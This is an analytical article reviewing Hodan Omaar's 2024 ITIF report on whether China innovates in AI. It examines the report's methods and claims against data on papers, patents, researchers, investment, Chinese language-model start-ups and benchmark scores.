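# Hodan Omaar's report "How Innovative Is China in AI?"

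## What the report is and how it reached its answer

*How Innovative Is China in AI?* is a policy report by Hodan Omaar on artificial intelligence in China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published it on 26 August 2024. Omaar concludes that China no longer merely copies Western AI, will probably catch up with the United States, and may overtake it. Omaar also concludes that American policy should aim to keep a lead rather than hold China back. The report ends with eight recommendations for Congress and the White House.

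Much of the report is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content. Within that field, Omaar pays most attention to large language models, which learn to interpret and produce language by training on large amounts of text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other parts cover AI as a whole, including older branches such as facial recognition, and results for the two can differ. Omaar finds, for instance, that China leads the world in AI research publications overall but is only level with the United States in publications on generative AI.

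### The author, the publisher and the money

Omaar, the report's sole author, was then a senior policy manager at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. Omaar had previously worked as a technology-risk consultant in London and an economist at a blockchain start-up in Berlin. ITIF now lists Omaar as a former employee on its page *Hodan Omaar*. In the acknowledgments, Omaar thanks Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, and Daniel Castro, the Center's director. Both had already published on whether China was catching up, and Omaar cites both.

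ITIF was founded in 2006, describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and takes money from corporations, foundations and individuals. In July 2026, its *Our Supporters* page listed Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, AT&T and Cisco among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The 2024 list may have been different. Large technology companies stand to gain from some of Omaar's recommendations, such as a bigger tax credit for research and restraint in antitrust cases, so the funding is more relevant to the policy advice than to the factual findings. Most of the numbers come from outside bodies such as Stanford University and the World Intellectual Property Organization, where anyone can look them up.

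The report is part of a series, funded by the Smith Richardson Foundation, in which ITIF assessed how innovative Chinese industries are under the question "Can China Innovate?" Other reports in the series cover biopharmaceuticals, chemicals, consumer electronics, nuclear power, semiconductors, robotics and quantum technologies. The choice between "copier" and "innovator" that runs through Omaar's text therefore comes from a question ITIF asked about every industry in the series, whether or not the question suited AI especially well.

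### Three methods and no score

Omaar warns that any country's capacity to innovate is difficult to measure, and that China's is harder than most because the country discloses much less about its industry and technology under Xi Jinping than it used to. The report combines company case studies, conversations with experts, and international data.

The case studies in the ITIF report cover Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Both companies build large language models and have roots in Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two Tsinghua professors founded Zhipu, and one of Moonshot's founders is a former student of one of them. The press counts both companies among the "AI tigers", a group of Chinese generative AI start-ups that also includes Baichuan AI and MiniMax. Omaar describes the two as leading companies and gives no other reason for choosing them. They are a narrow sample, since neither case study covers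 a big established company such as Alibaba or Huawei, or the use of AI in factories. One of the experts Omaar consulted thought that Chinese strategy puts specialised industrial uses ahead of general-purpose language models.

ITIF's second method was to interview experts on the Chinese AI industry from around the world and hold a roundtable with them. They spoke anonymously unless they asked to be named. The report relies heavily on these conversations, from which Omaar draws three main points: state money reaches promising firms in regions private investors tend to overlook, a set of start-ups around Tsinghua is doing original work, and China can build models as good as American ones and sometimes better. The report refers to "several experts" without saying how many there were or what kind of employers they work for. Anonymity is reasonable if it lets people talk frankly about China, but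 Omaar could have given the number of interviewees without identifying them.

The third method is a review of data on research papers, patents, talent and infrastructure. Infrastructure here means the data available for training AI systems and "compute", the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run them. Omaar calls this material "innovation inputs", which is a fair label for most of it, because having many researchers and chips gives a country the means to innovate but doesn't show that its firms have done so.

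Omaar never defines "innovative" or gives a rule for weighing the evidence. China is ahead on some measures and behind on others, so the overall verdict is a judgement that readers can't calculate from the measures themselves.

ITIF had previously used a different method. The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (August 2019) compared China, the European Union and the United States on 30 metrics in six categories: talent, research, development, adoption (the use of AI by firms and other organisations), data and hardware. Castro and McLaughlin (2021) updated it under the same title, with new data for 15 of the metrics and one additional metric.

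| Points out of 100 | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |
| 2021 | 44.6 | 32.0 | 23.3 |
| 2021, adjusted for size of workforce | 58.0 | 17.8 | 24.2 |

Castro and McLaughlin made each metric worth between one and five points, depending on how important they thought it was. Each region usually received points in proportion to its share of the three regions' combined total. For example, China had 214 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States 113 and the European Union 91, so China received 51 percent of the points for supercomputers, the United States 27 percent and the European Union 22 percent. For several metrics that needed qualitative judgement as well as numbers, the regions received points according to their rank.

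Because of those weights, the American lead in the total score grew slightly, from 11.9 points to 12.6, even though China narrowed the gap or extended its lead on more than half of the updated metrics. The United States did extremely well on a few heavily weighted metrics, above all venture capital and private equity funding. A reader who thinks funding deserves fewer points can change its weight and recalculate the total. Omaar's 2024 report takes individual figures from both comparisons but does not update the score. It also drops adoption as a category of measurement, which is odd because half of its recommendations are about adoption.

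Castro and McLaughlin also predicted that China would probably close the gap eventually unless American policy changed significantly. ITIF made this forecast three years before Omaar's report, when its own index showed the American lead holding.

### Three claims

Omaar's argument consists of three claims. Each needs different evidence, and one can be true even if another is false. For example, a country can invent a great deal and still be behind, or catch up by copying well.

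The first is that the "narrative that China is merely a copier is false and outdated". The word "merely" makes this fairly easy to defend, since a handful of original products would be enough. It is harder to decide what counts as original. According to the report, Zhipu's language model uses the transformer, a design that Google scientists published in 2017, and so do OpenAI's GPT models. If building on someone else's published invention were copying, OpenAI would be a copier too. Omaar argues that Zhipu is original because it trains its model in a new way, by combining two existing techniques. But one of the interviewed experts said that many of the new Chinese companies were trying to repeat OpenAI's success with ChatGPT. Both can be true, and without a definition of "original" it is hard to say how far the expert's remark counts against the claim.

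The report's second claim, stated on its cover, is that it is "only a matter of time" before China matches, if not surpasses, the early American lead. Omaar gives no year, so nothing that happens by a particular date could prove the prediction wrong. The prediction also fits poorly with the report's advice on staying ahead, which can only buy time if China is bound to catch up. If the right policies could preserve the lead, then whether China catches up depends on what Washington does, a condition Castro and McLaughlin had spelled out in 2021. Omaar says clearly that China has many companies with powerful models, but that "U.S. models currently outperform them". The argument is about how fast the gap is closing, and the main evidence is a Chinese-language benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models.

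Omaar's third claim is that American efforts to hold China back "are unlikely to succeed". These are chiefly export controls, which have limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Omaar gives two reasons. First, Chinese companies get around the controls, for example by training their models on rented computers in public clouds, though stricter enforcement might stop this. Second, the controls push China to develop its own chips and systems, and stricter enforcement could strengthen that push. The experts disagreed on this claim, and some told Omaar that the controls were already hurting Chinese AI in the short term.

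### What the press release made of it

ITIF used stronger terms in its press release for the report, where Omaar describes a Chinese AI ecosystem that rivals the American one and is "producing cutting-edge models that exceed those of its global peers". Omaar adds that if the trend continues, the United States may soon be the one copying China.

The line about models has some basis in the report, where the experts credit China with competitive and "sometimes superior" models and where certain Chinese models beat certain American ones on bilingual tests. But the release omits the word "sometimes" and the sentence about American models being ahead. It is also inconsistent, because its list of key findings describes Chinese models as "closing the performance gap", which implies that they are still behind.

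As an example of Chinese influence on the West, ITIF points to Llama 3-V, an AI model from Stanford University that closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by Tsinghua researchers and the Chinese start-up ModelBest. The borrowing went both ways, since the Chinese model drew on Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model; Omaar calls such models open-source.) ITIF also quotes ModelBest's co-founder, who acknowledged a significant gap between Chinese models and models such as GPT-4.

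The report and the press release differ less on export controls. Omaar writes in the report that the controls have had "limited success" and have helped to spur China's domestic industry, while the release calls them "counterproductive". That is a stronger claim, because it is true only if the controls have helped Chinese developers more than they have hurt them, and Omaar does not compare the two effects.

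### Where ITIF placed AI a month later

Atkinson's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (September 2024) brings the whole series together and supplies several things missing from the AI report, including a definition of leading-edge innovation. As a rough rule, ITIF says a firm's work qualifies if it comes no more than a year after something similar first appeared elsewhere in the world, and if a significant part of the product is new. Copying means relying largely on technology and features that non-Chinese products already have. Atkinson admits that applying the rule takes judgement. It also fits some industries better than others, since a year is a much longer delay in language models than in chemicals. Moonshot launched its chatbot, Kimi, in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, just within the one-year limit.

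ITIF's staff also rated 44 Chinese companies from 1, for a complete copier, to 10, for a firm at or beyond the leading edge. The average was 6, which Atkinson takes to mean perhaps two years behind, with some original innovation. Zhipu got an 8, the same as the electric-car maker BYD and among the five highest scores. ITIF ranks the review of indicators such as patents and citations as the "least useful" of the three methods in the summary study, but such indicators fill the longest chapter of Omaar's report. Atkinson also says that ITIF mostly did not interview experts in China, partly because the Communist Party restricts what they may share with foreigners and partly because ITIF doubted that their answers would be objective.

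The summary table covers ten industries and places China ahead of the world's leaders in nuclear power, level with them in electric vehicles and batteries, and behind them in chemicals, machine tools, biopharmaceuticals and semiconductors. AI is in the middle group with robotics, quantum technology and displays, where China is rated "near" the leaders, with "rapid" progress. In the key takeaways, however, Atkinson lists AI among the sectors where China "lags behind for now". The two descriptions are compatible, since a country near the lead is still behind it, but they give rather different impressions.

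The summary is also more cautious than Omaar about what comes next. Its chapter on AI repeats much of the August argument, but with the caveat that it "remains to be seen" whether China can overtake the United States. Atkinson says the study did not set out to predict technological developments, but its cover has the closest thing to a dated prediction in either report: in many of the fields where China has not yet pulled ahead, Chinese firms "will likely equal or surpass Western firms within a decade or so".

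## Research papers, patents, researchers and data

When ITIF reviewed China's innovation inputs in 2024, China led the United States in AI patents and in AI papers overall, and more of the world's top AI researchers had studied there. The United States led on most indicators of quality, such as how often other researchers cite a country's work. How close China had come therefore depends considerably on how much one trusts those indicators, and several of them have changed since.

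### Papers and citations

ITIF reports that the five institutions that publish the most AI papers are all Chinese. As of 2023, China had about 12,450 publications on generative AI and the United States had 12,030, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. These totals give a trivial paper the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer, so Omaar also looks at citations.

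The United States was well ahead in highly cited generative AI research. The ten organisations with the most-cited work included five American ones (Alphabet, the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Meta and MIT) and only one from China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in ninth place. The American total would be six with DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Alphabet. Omaar leaves it out of the five but includes it among US-owned companies a paragraph later. The text also mistakenly says that half of the ten organisations that publish the most are Chinese. The figure beside it lists four Chinese organisations (the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Zhejiang University) and five American ones.

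ITIF puts more weight on the kind of organisation on these lists. In WIPO's longer top-20 rankings, every company is American-owned, while every Chinese entry is a university or research institute. Omaar considers this a major reason for American leadership, because companies that do their own research can quickly turn it into products. That is plausible, but a ranking of cited papers can't confirm it, since it doesn't show what happened to the ideas after publication. Research can also reach the market through start-ups, and Omaar reports that Tsinghua's professors and graduates founded several leading ones.

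The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly statistical survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives newer figures. It counts English-language papers on all kinds of AI. In 2024 China accounted for 17.8 percent of them and the United States for 7.3 percent. Chinese papers received 20.6 percent of all citations and American papers 12.6 percent, so the United States no longer leads in total citations. It still leads in average citations per paper. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives about 1.7 for the United States and 1.2 for China.

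These shares are uncertain because Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39 percent of the 2024 papers, probably due to a change in what its database records. If those papers have the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share is about 29 percent and the American share about 12 percent, but a different mix could change the gap considerably.

A narrower measure is how many of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers each country contributed to. According to Stanford HAI, American authors contributed to 64 of these papers in 2021 and Chinese authors to 33. In 2024 the figures were 46 and 41, so the American lead shrank from 31 papers to five. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. The 2024 list may still change because its papers have had little time to collect citations.

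The point about companies is also dated. Tencent and Baidu both had papers in the top 100 between 2021 and 2024, so American companies are not the only ones writing heavily cited research in AI as a whole. Industry produced 18 percent of China's AI papers in 2024, compared with roughly a quarter of America's. Stanford HAI credits industry with six of the top 100 papers of 2024, down from 17 in 2021, although companies built more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025. The leading laboratories now disclose much less about their systems, and papers have become a poorer guide to corporate research in both countries.

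### Patents

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, so patent counts show how many inventions people thought worth protecting. ITIF's main figures are for 2022 and come from the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index. The totals, ratios and percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| AI patents, 2022 | China | United States | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
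| Granted | 35,310 | 12,080 | 2.9 times |
| Not granted | 80,460 | 15,110 | 5.3 times |
| Total | 115,770 | 27,190 | 4.3 times |
| Share granted | 30.5% | 44.4% | |

China's lead is smaller in grants than in applications because a smaller share of its applications had been granted. The bottom row can't be treated as a pass rate, though, because examiners may still have been considering some of the other applications. Omaar also describes the totals as filings by Chinese organisations and the grants as decisions of the Chinese patent office. These cover different sets of applications, since foreign companies apply for patents in China and Chinese companies apply abroad.

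China's patent lead is larger in generative AI, at more than six to one. According to WIPO figures that ITIF cites, China has published more generative AI patents every year since 2017 than all other countries combined. Thirteen of the 20 largest owners are Chinese, including ten companies, and the top three are Tencent, Ping An Insurance and Baidu. Chinese companies, like American ones, were clearly working on generative AI by 2023, but their work appeared more in patents than in widely cited papers.

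Omaar gives two possible reasons for China's lead: it has more data, which firms can turn into many patentable applications, and in 2017 it widened the range of AI inventions eligible for a patent. Lawyers disagree about the second reason, and some think the change brought China's rules closer to Europe's, which are stricter than America's.

The main evidence on patent quality is how often applicants also file in another jurisdiction. They did so for 32 percent of AI patents first filed in the United States, compared with 4 percent of those first filed in China. Filing abroad requires more fees, translations and lawyers, and another examination, so owners mostly do it for inventions they expect to be valuable. But a firm that sells only in China has little reason to patent elsewhere, however good its invention is, while large American technology companies sell almost everywhere. The percentages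 are also old, since ITIF takes them from a 2019 WIPO report, though MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, still puts the international share of Chinese patent applications below 10 percent.

ITIF also compares AI patent applications filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor begin seeking protection in many countries with one application. In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation counted 11 such applications per million workers in the United States and one per million in China. China has several times as many workers, so the gap in absolute numbers is much narrower.

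By 2024 China accounted for 74 percent of the world's newly granted AI patents and the United States for 12 percent, Stanford HAI found. That is about six Chinese grants for each American one, double the ratio in the ITIF report, though some of the increase may come from changes in how the AI Index counts. But American patents received 52 percent of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, while Chinese patents received 30 percent. American patents are older on average and have had longer to collect citations, but age doesn't explain the whole gap. Ten years after publication, 19 percent of American patents have no citations, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones. Stanford HAI warns that inventors tend to cite patents from their own country and that researchers dispute how well citations measure technological impact.

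Omaar argues that even poor Chinese patents matter to American inventors because they add to the "prior art", which is everything already published anywhere in the world, including patent documents in Chinese. Examiners compare an invention with the prior art to decide whether it is new, as a patent requires. The more Chinese documents there are, the more an American applicant has to search and translate, and the more likely it is that one of them describes something similar. This is true whether or not the Chinese office approved the earlier application or anyone used the invention. However, a document has to disclose something specific to be of much use to an examiner, and Chinese inventors face the same prior art. Stanford HAI offers some support for the argument, reporting that American filings frequently cite Chinese AI patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less.

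### Researchers

ITIF's figures on talent come from MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, which studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The conference accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022, and MacroPolo treats these researchers as roughly the top fifth in AI. It looks separately at an elite of about 2 percent.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) defines a researcher's origin as the country of their undergraduate degree, so someone who went to college in Beijing counts as Chinese regardless of their citizenship or where they work now. Omaar does not explain this definition, but writes that China "produced" the researchers, which fairly describes what MacroPolo measured.

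| Share of researchers worldwide | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth: first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Top fifth: working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Top 2 percent: first degree in China | 10% | 26% |
| Top 2 percent: first degree in the US | 35% | 28% |

The first two rows give a rough estimate of the share of graduates who stay in China or return. If everyone working in China had also studied there, 38 percent of China's top-fifth graduates would have been working there in 2019 and 60 percent in 2022. The true figures must be a little lower, because some people working in China studied elsewhere.

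ITIF also describes the United States as where the largest share of top Chinese researchers ends up, but for the top fifth in 2022, that is true only of those who went abroad. About two-fifths of top researchers worked in the United States that year, down from almost three-fifths in 2019, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) reports that 38 percent of those at American institutions had come from China. Multiplying the two shares gives about 15 percent of the world's top-fifth researchers who had studied in China and worked in the United States. Nearly all of the 28 percent who worked in China had probably studied there too.

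The same ITIF article shows how much American AI depends on researchers from China. At American institutions, 37 percent of researchers came from the United States and slightly more came from China, up from 27 percent in 2019. A growing supply of Chinese graduates can strengthen both countries, and counting researchers by origin does not measure which country benefits more.

The 2024 report gives the countries of origin of the top 2 percent of AI researchers, but not where they work. 26 percent came from China and 28 percent from the United States. MacroPolo found that the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for this group. It had 65 percent of them in 2019 and a smaller share in 2022, according to ITIF's 2025 article. Including workplaces would have made China look further behind the United States than the origin figures alone suggest.

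The number of top-fifth researchers in the United States may have grown between 2019 and 2022, even though the country's share of them fell from three-fifths to two-fifths. MacroPolo notes that NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the United States had about a quarter more top-fifth researchers in 2022 than in 2019.

Omaar adds some evidence that fewer Chinese students are leaving for America. Among Tsinghua graduates in all subjects, the share who went to study in the United States fell from 11 percent in 2018 to 3 percent in 2021. ITIF points out that the share going to Britain did not fall and that more went to Singapore, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation. Omaar also claims that China "lags behind in upskilling existing workers", but gives no data or source. Data on NeurIPS authors can't settle that question,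 because most of the people who put AI to use in a company are not researchers.

NeurIPS chose its 2022 papers before ChatGPT came out, so MacroPolo's figures predate the generative AI boom. Stanford HAI has newer data on authors and inventors, but the data come from Zeki, which covers only talent outside China, so a direct comparison isn't possible. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the latest year alone. More still arrive than leave, and the United States has by far the most AI authors and inventors of the countries covered, about 220,000 in 2025.

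### Data

AI systems learn from examples, so a country with more data might be able to train better systems. Omaar warns against comparing totals alone and likens data to labour, because a large workforce helps an economy only if it has the right skills. In Omaar's view, China has the most data but is behind in its quality and variety, and much of it is in forms computers can't read.

ITIF's supporting figure is wrong. Omaar writes that in 2023 Chinese companies produced 22 percent more data than the year before but "digitized and stored only about 3 percent more". The source is China's first national data survey, *全国数据资源调查报告（2023年）* (2024), by 国家工业信息安全发展研究中心, a state research centre for industrial information security. In the survey, 2.9 percent is the share of that year's data that was kept, 0.95 out of 32.85 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), not a growth rate. It also covers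 the whole country, including government bodies and personal devices. The news story that ITIF cites, Xinhua's *China reports production of 32.85 ZB of data in 2023* (2024), includes the 22 percent rise but no 3 percent figure.

China's stock of stored data has been growing almost as fast as its data output. In 2024 output rose by 25 percent and the stock by 21 percent, according to 国家工业信息安全发展研究中心's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*. In 2025 they rose by 27 and 21 percent, according to GMT8 Press' *National Data Resource Survey Report (2025) released*.

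Keeping 2.9 percent of new data isn't necessarily a weakness. Much new data consists of temporary records from machines and sensors, which have little use once the process is over. According to the 2023 survey, some valuable data is also lost, because firms lack the tools to exploit it and storage costs more than they expect to gain. Without an equivalent American figure, the 2.9 percent doesn't show whether China wastes more data than the United States.

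Other findings in the surveys support Omaar's general point better. In 2023 companies had not used 39 percent of their stored data for a year, and the researchers found that little of the country's data was fit for training AI. By 2025 China had more than 110,000 "high-quality" datasets, GMT8 Press reports. Their combined size had more than doubled in a year, but they made up only about 0.04 percent of all stored data. Software also inflates the totals, since AI and system software generated 26.92 of the 52.26 zettabytes China produced in 2025, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026).

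ITIF has stronger evidence on access to data. The Chinese state collects a great deal of data from surveillance and traffic cameras, and private firms can use some of it when they work for the government, for example on managing traffic. Omaar cites *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), which examined nearly 1,900 government contracts for facial recognition. The study found that firms whose contracts gave them access to high-quality government data went on to produce significantly more commercial AI software than firms without such access. This is stronger evidence than any national total because it links firms' access to particular data with the software they later made. One would still want to rule out that the better firms won the better contracts.

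Omaar concludes that Chinese firms are "certainly leaders" in facial recognition. In July 2024 they had about a quarter of the 25 best algorithms in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and three of the top ten, although firms from other countries held most of the places. Government data is especially useful to these firms because the state owns so much camera footage, and the software they build for the police does much the same job as the software they sell to shops and offices. A Chinese start-up building a chatbot gains far less from government cameras, because language models learn mainly from text, much of which developers in any country can collect from the internet.

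## Investment, start-ups and language models

American AI companies have raised far more money than Chinese ones. ITIF treats venture capital and private equity as a sign of a country's capacity to innovate, because inventors need funding to develop and sell what they invent. Its figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which relies on the company database Crunchbase. The last row and the last column are ratios calculated from these figures.

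| 2014–2024 | China (mainland) | United States | US relative to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 1,944 | 9,500 | 4.9 times |
| Investments | 8,194 | 59,534 | 7.3 times |
| Estimated total value | $85.7 billion | $605.4 billion | 7.1 times |
| Average investment | $10.5 million | $10.2 million | about equal |

The American total is seven times as large because American companies closed seven times as many deals. The average deal was worth about $10 million in both countries. The table doesn't show how much either country spent on developing models, because an average can obscure a few very large funding rounds and Crunchbase's AI category includes companies that only apply AI.

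Omaar also cites OECD data for 2023 alone, when venture investment in AI was about $55 billion in the United States and just under $20 billion in China, a ratio of less than three to one. According to The Next Web (2026), private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The sources use different definitions, so their figures don't form a proper trend, but a gap this large doesn't suggest that private investment in China has been catching up.

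ITIF writes in its key takeaways that foreign investment in Chinese generative AI "is growing", led by the Saudi oil company Aramco. The only example is a 2024 funding round of roughly $400 million for Zhipu, in which Aramco's venture arm took part, and one deal can't show that investment is growing.

### Government venture funds

Omaar argues that the Chinese state partly fills the gap. It mainly uses government guidance funds, which are state-directed investment funds that raise public and private money for projects matching government aims. Local governments also give subsidies, and at least 16 offered companies vouchers for cheap computing power.

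The evidence on the funds comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), in which Beraja, Peng and colleagues traced the funds' investments between 2000 and 2023. The funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms through more than 20,000 transactions. Much of this money passed through other funds first, so the economists followed it through up to four layers of ownership to find the firms that received it.

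The $184 billion in state investment is not comparable with the $85.7 billion in ITIF's table, and adding the two would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues searched the business descriptions in China's company register for keywords, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and classed about 1.4 million firms as AI firms. They found nearly five times as many state-funded AI firms as the table has Chinese AI companies of any kind. The periods also differ, and some deals may be in both datasets. The study itself allows a fairer comparison. AI firms received 23 percent of the money from government funds and 21 percent of the money from private ones, so by that measure the state favored AI only slightly more than private investors did.

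Omaar concedes that guidance funds in general have disappointed, often raising less than planned, failing to invest what they raised, and duplicating one another's work. But Omaar credits funds "created specifically for AI firms" with reaching poorer inland regions, picking weaker-looking firms that then grow faster, and attracting private investors. This distinction is mistaken, because the study behind these claims covers government funds of all kinds, and only a small share of them invested solely in AI. Omaar is largely describing the AI investments of the same funds that the report calls underwhelming.

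The geographic finding is the most reliable. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. The government spreads its money roughly in line with where AI firms are.

Beraja and colleagues measured growth by the amount of software a firm produced, not by its sales or profits, so the faster growth of government-backed firms is less impressive than it sounds. These firms had increased their output by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, more than privately backed firms had. However, the privately backed firms had already produced three times as much software when they received investment, and they remained ahead in total output. In a hypothetical case, a firm that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by only 400 percent but has made far more.

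Government money came first in about 71 percent of the firms that received both government and private investment, but that could be because government funds invest earlier. The economists have somewhat better evidence that being chosen by a government fund attracts private investors, who were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked a firm directly than when the money had come through another fund. Those investors may still have been responding to the firm's political backing and not its technology. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the study, concludes that it "remains unclear" whether the money was well spent.

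### Tsinghua and the two case studies

Omaar traces much of China's start-up scene to Tsinghua University, which supplies founders, research facilities and money from its investment vehicles. Its staff or graduates founded Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and MiniMax. Zhipu began in a Tsinghua laboratory and has invested in younger companies with Tsinghua connections, including ModelBest and Shengshu. The university also builds its own models, and Stanford HAI credits it with 26 notable ones since 2014, tied with Stanford for the most of any university. It is harder to say how much Tsinghua's support contributed to the start-ups' success, since a university that admits many of China's best students would produce successful founders anyway.

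Zhipu was the larger of the two companies Omaar studied, with 800 employees and a valuation of $3 billion in May 2024. The case for its originality rests on the training method behind its General Language Model (GLM), which its researchers described in a 2022 paper. The method is easiest to understand when compared with two older ones on an example sentence, "The museum closed in March because the roof was leaking."

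Google's BERT is trained to predict individual missing words. If "March" is missing, it can use the words on both sides of the gap, which makes it good at interpreting text. OpenAI's GPT models use only the preceding words. Given "The museum closed in", a GPT model predicts the next word, adds it and predicts another, so it learns to write at length. GLM is trained to restore a whole missing stretch, such as "because the roof was". It uses the text on both sides, as BERT does, but fills the gap one word at a time, using the words it has already filled in, as GPT does.

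GLM's method is a real technical idea and more than a copy of GPT's. Omaar also calls GLM "highly accurate" in both Chinese and English, but gives no test in which its method beats GPT's with the same data and computing power. So even if the method is new, it may not be why Zhipu's models did well.

Moonshot specialised in long documents. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Moonshot promised "lossless long-context", meaning a very large window with no loss of earlier material. Its chatbot Kimi started with a window of 200,000 Chinese characters in October 2023. Baichuan soon announced 350,000, and in March 2024 Moonshot claimed 2 million.

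Omaar compares this with 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 3. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a model processes, and they don't correspond exactly to Chinese characters, so the ratio is only approximate. A more important problem is that both of Moonshot's figures come from the company itself and describe how much text Kimi accepts. Omaar doesn't report a separate test of whether Kimi uses all that text accurately, as "lossless" implies.

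Moonshot also illustrates how hard it is to assign an innovation to a country. The company is Chinese, but some of the research behind it took place at American institutions. Its co-founder Yang Zhilin published a well-known method for extending context windows during a period when he also did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Meta and Google Brain.

Omaar picked the two companies because they were leaders, so they can't show how common originality is in the industry. At least 262 Chinese start-ups were competing to release generative AI products at the time, and a study of the industry would also need a sample of those, including ones that failed. The expert who thought many new Chinese companies were imitating OpenAI also told Omaar that no breakthrough application had emerged.

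### Counting models

Omaar reports that the United States produced 61 notable machine learning models in 2023 and China produced 15. For foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, the figures were 109 and 20. Omaar cites a blog post by the Emerging Technology Observatory, but the more likely source is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which has both pairs of figures in nearly the same words.

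The two counts have different weaknesses. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or drew many citations. The count of foundation models comes from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford project that may miss some models from China, so the ratio of more than five to one may exaggerate the American lead. Stanford HAI warns of the possible omissions in a footnote, but ITIF leaves out the warning.

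Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* counts 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024, and the next edition counts 50 and 30 for 2025. The Next Web's conclusion that China doubled its output in a year is almost certainly wrong, because the later edition also reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025. Epoch AI must have since added enough older models to its data to raise the 2024 counts above 50 and 30. A safer comparison uses the counts first published for 2023 and 2025, in which the American lead fell from four to one to less than two to one. The number of models is still weak evidence of how good the best ones are.

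### Two readings of SuperCLUE

Omaar compares the quality of models using SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark that one of the interviewed experts recommended. It covers comprehension, coding, logic, calculation, role-playing and safety. Omaar compares the rankings for April and June 2024 and concludes that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models "is quickly closing".

| SuperCLUE score | April 2024 | June 2024 |
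|---|---|---|
| Best American model | 79 (GPT-4 Turbo, January version) | 81 (GPT-4o) |
| Best Chinese model | 73 (Baichuan3) | 77 (Qwen2-72B) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 77 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67 | 64 |
| Gemma-7B | 44 | 38 |

The American lead shrank from six points to four. Two readings taken two months apart are weak evidence of a trend, especially since the scores are whole numbers and rounding alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost four points. Omaar adds that the April gap was smaller than it had been the year before, but doesn't say by how much.

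The last four models in the table also appear under the same names in both months, yet each scored lower in June, which suggests that the questions or the marking had become harder. One way to allow for this is to compare scores with that of a model that didn't change. The best Chinese model was four points behind the April version of GPT-4 Turbo in April and two points ahead of it in June, a gain of six. The best American model gained four points by the same measure. So Chinese developers probably did improve very quickly that spring, but American ones were improving nearly as fast.

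In the key takeaways, ITIF describes Chinese models as outperforming some American ones in "bilingual benchmarks", but SuperCLUE tests Chinese, and Omaar gives no scores for English. A test in Chinese should favour companies that build mainly for Chinese users. American models still came first, which suggests that their overall lead was larger than four points.

Omaar also mistakenly writes that Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 tied for second place in June. The model in the table is its successor, Qwen2-72B. The largest Qwen 1.5 model had scored only 68 in April.

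ITIF's table contains stronger evidence about open-weight models than the comparison Omaar chose. Omaar points out that two Chinese models beat Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2, but Meta had already released Llama 3. In April the largest Llama 3 model scored 69 and the largest Qwen 1.5 model scored 68. In June Qwen2-72B scored 77. On this test at least, China had taken the lead in open-weight models two months before ITIF published the report.

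### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek did more than any other company to change opinions about Chinese AI, but Omaar's report gives it only one sentence, about its SuperCLUE score. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the top American model that February, about six months after ITIF had said it was a matter of time before China caught up. The two countries' models then traded first place several times, and by March 2026 Anthropic's best model was 2.7 percent ahead.

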